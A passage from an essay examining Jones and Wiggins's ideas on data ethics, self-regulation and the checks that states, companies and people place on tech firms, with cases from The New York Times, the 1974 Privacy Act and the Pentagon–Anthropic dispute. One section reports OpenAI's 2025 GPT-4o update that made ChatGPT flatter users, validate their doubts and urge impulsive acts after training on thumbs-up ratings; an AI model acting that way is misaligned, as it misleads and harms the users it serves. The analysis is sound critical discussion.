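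Wiggins's own example of an internal process comes from The New York Times, his employer at the time. Thomas and Wiggins report that the paper had a data governance committee and standard procedures for deleting data and protecting personal information. If the paper only needs to know how many people viewed a page, for instance, it doesn't need to keep the readers' identities. Two Times employees later gave a talk on how they had built a technical system to honour readers' privacy rights, according to Transcend's *A Comprehensive Look at The New York Times' Privacy System Implementation* (2021). Transcend, which hosted the talk, argues that policies need technical systems to enforce them.

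Deleting unneeded data is a good example of designing for ethics because it turns a principle into a routine that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement at the time. It is also relatively easy, since the paper loses little by discarding names it doesn't need, whereas the video service had to give up watch time. These accounts come from people involved in the work and describe procedures without measuring how well they worked.

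### Why better techniques don't settle justice

Engineers can build privacy and fairness into the mathematics, but this doesn't remove the need for judgement. In their book, Wiggins and Jones discuss several techniques. One, k-anonymity, alters a dataset until each person shares their identifying details with at least *k* − 1 others. Another, differential privacy, adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person. Both guard against re-identification. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, identified the Massachusetts governor's health records in supposedly anonymous data and emailed them to him. But adding more noise makes the data less useful, so someone has to decide how much usefulness to give up for privacy.

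Fairness has a similar difficulty, because some of its mathematical definitions are incompatible. Consider a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. One definition requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Another requires people who don't reoffend to have the same chance of a wrongly high score in every group. If the groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect score generally can't meet both definitions, and choosing between them means deciding whose errors matter more.

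Even a score that met the chosen definition of fairness could rest on unjust records. In *How Everything Became Data*, a review of the book, Tarnoff (2023) explains that crime data already reflects decisions about what to count as a crime and whom to police. Software trained on this data can send more police to the same neighbourhoods, where they then record more crime. Jones and Wiggins therefore want people to look at the whole system around an algorithm, including who has power in it. A city might need to ask whether to use the software at all, and it can't settle that with a fairness formula.

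### A flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI ran into almost exactly the problem Wiggins's third step is meant to catch. On the 24th and 25th, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on the 28th.

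OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake in unusual detail. During training, the company scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, so the new ratings may not have been the only cause. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

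Before launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had only these impressions as a reason to hold back the update. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest miss was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

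OpenAI had already taken the first of Wiggins's steps, defining its principles, because its published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy. It failed at the second step because no test before launch checked for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was adding a signal that could reward it. It did carry out the third step, and the testers noticed something that the numbers didn't show. But their warning didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style, so the right decision was less obvious at the time than it looks now.

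The case supports Wiggins's view that companies need to listen to people as well as measure them. It also shows that his procedure lacks a rule for which kind of evidence should prevail when the two disagree. OpenAI addressed this gap by promising to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. If it keeps these promises, testers' doubts will carry much more weight than they did in April 2025.

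### What if a company doesn't want to?

All of this advice is voluntary. OpenAI chose its own remedy and could drop it. A company can also follow all four steps and still launch the harmful version, or write principles so weak that no KPI conflicts with them. Jones and Wiggins's account of self-regulation implies that we should expect such behavior whenever the steps become expensive.

Wiggins can reply that he never presents the internal process as sufficient. Thomas and Wiggins class defining ethics and designing for it as internal forces on a company, and they list governments, the public and other companies as external forces. Spencer reports Wiggins's view that a company must see ethics as a good idea before it will define or design for it, and the external forces can give it a reason to. At The New York Times, preparing for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, helped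 focus the committee's discussions, as did the expectation of more laws. But a law that requires a company to protect its users may not specify which metric its engineers should stop maximising, and the newspaper still needed people who could turn legal duties into procedures for deleting data.

The reply is convincing up to a point, but it makes the value of the four steps depend on outside pressure. People can apply that pressure most easily when they can see the problem. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious enough for users to complain, and OpenAI thanked them for speaking up. A chatbot that flattered people just enough to please them might get few complaints and excellent ratings. At the invented video service, managers who faced no outside pressure could lower the floor to 58% and launch version B.

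## Which outside checks do they want, and would these be enough?

Jones and Wiggins look to governments, other companies and the public to put pressure on managers like these. In "Solutions beyond solutionism", the last chapter of their book, they describe an unstable three-player game between state, corporate and people power. The phrase comes from William Janeway, a venture capitalist who used it to explain how societies pay for innovation, and Wiggins changed its meaning considerably.

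### From financing innovation to limiting power

The players in Janeway's *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* are the state, the market economy and financial capitalism. The state pays for basic research without expecting a profit. Speculators then pour money into building networks such as the internet, and businesses in the market economy find uses for them. When the bubble bursts, employers and workers suffer too, and they turn to the state for relief. Janeway calls the arrangement "dynamic and unstable". The state sets the rules for the other players but also needs their resources, and he says economic and financial interests can always capture it.

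Ordinary people are not a separate player in Janeway's game. In his 2017 column, Wiggins added users and data scientists. By 2019, Thomas and Wiggins were describing the players as government, people and companies, and attributing that version to Janeway, though it is Wiggins's own. His version is better suited to asking who can restrain a company, but it leaves out investors, who were on his 2017 list. That omission matters because, as Wiggins had pointed out, venture capital lets companies grow while losing money on every transaction. A company in that position can survive annoying its customers for quite a while.

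The game is unstable partly because each power depends on the others and none is united. Companies compete under rules that governments write, and they depend on staff who can quit. Jones told Future Hindsight that civil rights leaders have sometimes joined with companies to check the government, even though such allies may have to "hold their nose". The powers also change at different speeds. In the same interview, Wiggins said technology changes quickly, markets almost as quickly, norms more slowly and laws slowest of all, although norms can shift surprisingly fast.

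Wiggins told Hendrix that the game may never settle. This gives him hope because today's dominant companies need not stay dominant. But restraints on companies may not last either.

### What each power can do

Governments can regulate or sue companies, and companies may change their behaviour merely for fear of either. Wiggins's example is the GDPR. Facebook kept a tool that raised an alert when a user seemed at risk of suicide out of the EU. Wiggins describes this as a government protecting people who give Facebook their attention and data. The regulation may also have denied some of them help. Jones warns against looking only to Congress or the EU. He told Future Hindsight that much of the most important advocacy was happening in cities and states, particularly over face recognition, which people quickly come to accept as normal once a city introduces it.

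Companies can also restrain one another. Apple revoked Facebook's and Google's developer certificates, which let them run their own apps on iPhones, after both violated its privacy policies. Apple didn't need a new law or a court case to do this, but it could act only because it controls the iPhone. The public had no say in Apple's rules and couldn't have made Apple enforce them. Thomas and Wiggins also mention companies that sell privacy as a feature, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo, and count the press among the companies that influence others.

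People can refuse to give a company their money, data or labour, which Thomas and Wiggins call consumer, data and talent boycotts. A data boycott is probably the hardest to organise, because one person's data is worth little to a large platform, while leaving may mean losing touch with friends. Jones suggests starting smaller, by questioning new software at a school or workplace before agreeing to use it. Wiggins thinks paying for news helps too. Plenty of smart people called The New York Times paywall ridiculous when it was introduced in 2011, and he argues that people who insist on free information are effectively consenting to advertising and surveillance. He was working for the Times when he said this, so his employer stood to gain if more people paid for news.

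The talent boycott has the clearest examples. In 2018, Google engineers protested against Project Maven and a censored search engine for China. Microsoft engineers objected to a military contract for the company's HoloLens headsets, and Amazon engineers objected to selling face recognition to police. Wiggins thinks most engineers underestimate their power. He recalls data scientists wishing their company had another firm's ethics policy, though they could have pressed for one together.

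He also wrote in 2017 that companies would need such people "at least for the foreseeable future". Their leverage depends on being hard to replace, so it shrinks as AI does more of the programming. The protests also show that a concession won by threatening to leave may not last, since Google later dropped its weapons pledge.

### The law that left companies out

In 1974 Congress considered a law that could have provided a more durable limit, a story Tarnoff retells from the book. Senator Sam Ervin, who had chaired the Senate's Watergate committee, introduced a bill to make control of personal data "a right of every American citizen". It covered databases held by businesses as well as by the government. Congress debated privacy and also the harm that automatic decisions might do, especially to people with less power.

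The bill had support from both parties, but businesses opposed it. One credit card company warned that limiting the flow of information would raise costs for industry and consumers. Under this pressure, Congress narrowed the bill, and the Privacy Act of 1974 applied only to the federal government. Later laws, such as the 1996 act on health information, limited some corporate uses of data but mostly left the private sector alone.

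In the same year, Congress also required review boards for government-funded research. Both 1974 measures restrained people who held power over others, but exempted most private business. Wiggins told Hendrix that people in the 1970s worried about the state having all the data, not about companies having it. Ervin's bill shows that this is too simple, since some legislators worried about both.

Jones and Wiggins take the episode as evidence that the present arrangement wasn't inevitable. After the bill failed, they write, the free use of personal data "came to seem a natural state of affairs". Jones says that historians study such decisions because people forget that anyone made them. In March 2026 he told Bordonaro something similar about surveillance, that the internet and generative AI "don't produce that law". A new technology may give people a reason to change the law, but they still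 have to decide what it will say.

The history supports a fairly modest version of this claim. It shows that legislators had a serious alternative and that identifiable opponents defeated it. It doesn't show that the stronger bill could have passed, or that businesses would have failed to weaken it later. Still, companies needed to lobby for commercial data collection, which is hard to explain if it simply came with computers.

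Leaving companies out also weakened the limits on government. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, describes a "data broker loophole" that lets the government get around the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. An agency that would otherwise need a warrant can buy the information from a broker. So a law that covers only the state may not restrain it very well, which supports Wiggins's advice not to rely on one power.

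### Do they overrate choice?

Tarnoff agrees that the history of data could have gone differently, but he thinks this is "only half the truth". People choose within constraints and incentives, and he says Jones and Wiggins pay too little attention to the capitalism and imperialism that shaped them. Readers who think the past was freely chosen may underestimate what it would take to change the future. Regulation, antitrust enforcement and worker activism are probably enough if the damage comes from a mismatch between new technology and existing values. But if it comes from the way the economy works, Tarnoff argues, people will have to build new structures.

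Jones gave a partial answer before the review appeared. He told Hendrix that ChatGPT depended on lax privacy rules, a form of company that can bear enormous costs, and much underpaid labour around the world. He called that form of company a distinctive product of US corporate law. These are structures in Tarnoff's sense, and Jones plainly doesn't think an engineer could have wished them away. He adds that they aren't permanent, because people made the laws and can change them.

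This answers the charge that they ignore structure, but not Tarnoff's practical worry. The Ervin story fits his account at least as well as theirs, since the companies that the bill would have restrained helped decide its contents. Janeway's original game accounts for this better than Wiggins's version, because it treats the capture of the state as a constant danger. If corporate power can shape state power, counting the three checks as separate overstates how much protection the public has.

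Tarnoff's programme is less developed than his criticism. He points to truckers who smash the electronic monitors their bosses install, communities that build their own broadband networks, and gig workers who organise despite the apps that isolate them. These are promising, but he doesn't explain how they would grow into something that could restrain Google. Wiggins acknowledges that it will take a long time to dismantle the power of a few companies that depend on advertising.

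### Extinction and learned helplessness

In May 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about his fear of AI gaining power over humans. The host of Future Hindsight asked Wiggins and Jones whether AI would dominate people. Wiggins thought this was unlikely in our lifetime, because humans create, deploy and maintain AI. He was more concerned about systems that were already worsening inequality and making decisions people could hardly understand or challenge. Jones said there was a danger of "talking about the wrong things a lot of the time", but he also thought the discussion would be richer if people raised both kinds of criticism.

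Wiggins's reason isn't strong. OpenAI's staff built and maintained the flattering version of ChatGPT and still released behaviour they hadn't intended. That is very far from AI domination, but it shows that making a system doesn't guarantee control over it. Even an unlikely catastrophe can also be worth a lot of effort to prevent.

The book's last chapter also quotes an article on algorithmic injustice that asks readers to resist "apocalypse-saturated discourse on AI" because it encourages "learned helplessness", in which people stop trying because they believe nothing they do will matter. The warning is partly a prediction about how people will respond to talk of extinction, and events in autumn 2026 give some evidence about it. Neither Jones nor Wiggins is known to have commented on those events. Jones's later public work has mostly been historical, including a 2025 lecture on Netflix and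 machine learning that Harvard University announced in *Frederick A. Jakobiec Lecture featuring Matthew L. Jones*.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then urged others to do the same in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law, and Reason attacked it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence'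 Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

Fear of extinction led these people to use the tools that Wiggins recommends rather than give up. The resignations and Bengio's appeal amount to a talent boycott, and the bill is an attempt to use state power. But they are researchers and legislators, with far more influence than most people have. Someone who uses a chatbot at work and reads that it may end the world could still conclude that nothing can be done.

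The worry about distraction is harder to test. A legislator who spends a year on superintelligence has less time for unfair decisions about welfare or bail, although a law that opened companies to inspection might help with both. Jones and Wiggins's case against self-regulation applies whichever danger people put first, because if a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its news feed harms users, it certainly shouldn't be the only judge of whether its AI could kill them.

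Bengio's advice also has a drawback. The staff most willing to resign over safety are often the ones most willing to object from inside, as Google's Ethical AI team did with some success. Their leaving puts pressure on a company only if the company struggles to replace them or if customers and governments react. Otherwise, the company may end up with fewer internal critics.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

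Anthropic wanted to keep limits on what Claude could do, and the US government wanted them removed. The military was already using Claude on classified systems, under a contract that banned its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Months of negotiations over these restrictions failed. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Anthropic sued in March.

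Hegseth had used two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and that Hegseth's action was "arbitrary and capricious" (Xinhua, *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful*, 2026). In her view, the government wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.

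On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company does not become a supply-chain risk under this law by openly holding a customer to agreed limits, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The ruling kept Anthropic out of military contracts, while Lin's decision continued to block the wider ban on federal use and the order to contractors.

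Neither Jones nor Wiggins is known to have discussed the case, although Jones is planning books on how the US government built its surveillance powers after 2001. Their framework can accommodate it, since they expect companies to check governments sometimes, and the split between the courts shows how divided a state can be. But the case is awkward for anyone who sees the state mainly as the public's protection against companies, because one part of the state punished a company for limits that many privacy advocates would want by law.

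Other companies made Anthropic's refusal less effective. *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing. After a public backlash, OpenAI amended the deal to say that its systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, and to exclude the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. Public pressure achieved something Anthropic's refusal alone had not. But the word "intentionally" still leaves some room for surveillance. EPIC notes that under one surveillance law the government collects Americans' communications "incidentally" and then claims a right to search them without a warrant. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use".

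There is also a democratic argument against Anthropic's position. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, so perhaps elected officials should decide how the military uses its tools. Anthropic replied that AI isn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Jones and Wiggins's game explains how each side can press the other, but not which side ought to win. Settling that requires an argument about what the military should be allowed to do, preferably in a legislature that can bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers.

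In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a company that wants to keep an ethical limit will have to weigh the risk of angering the government as well as losing sales. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.
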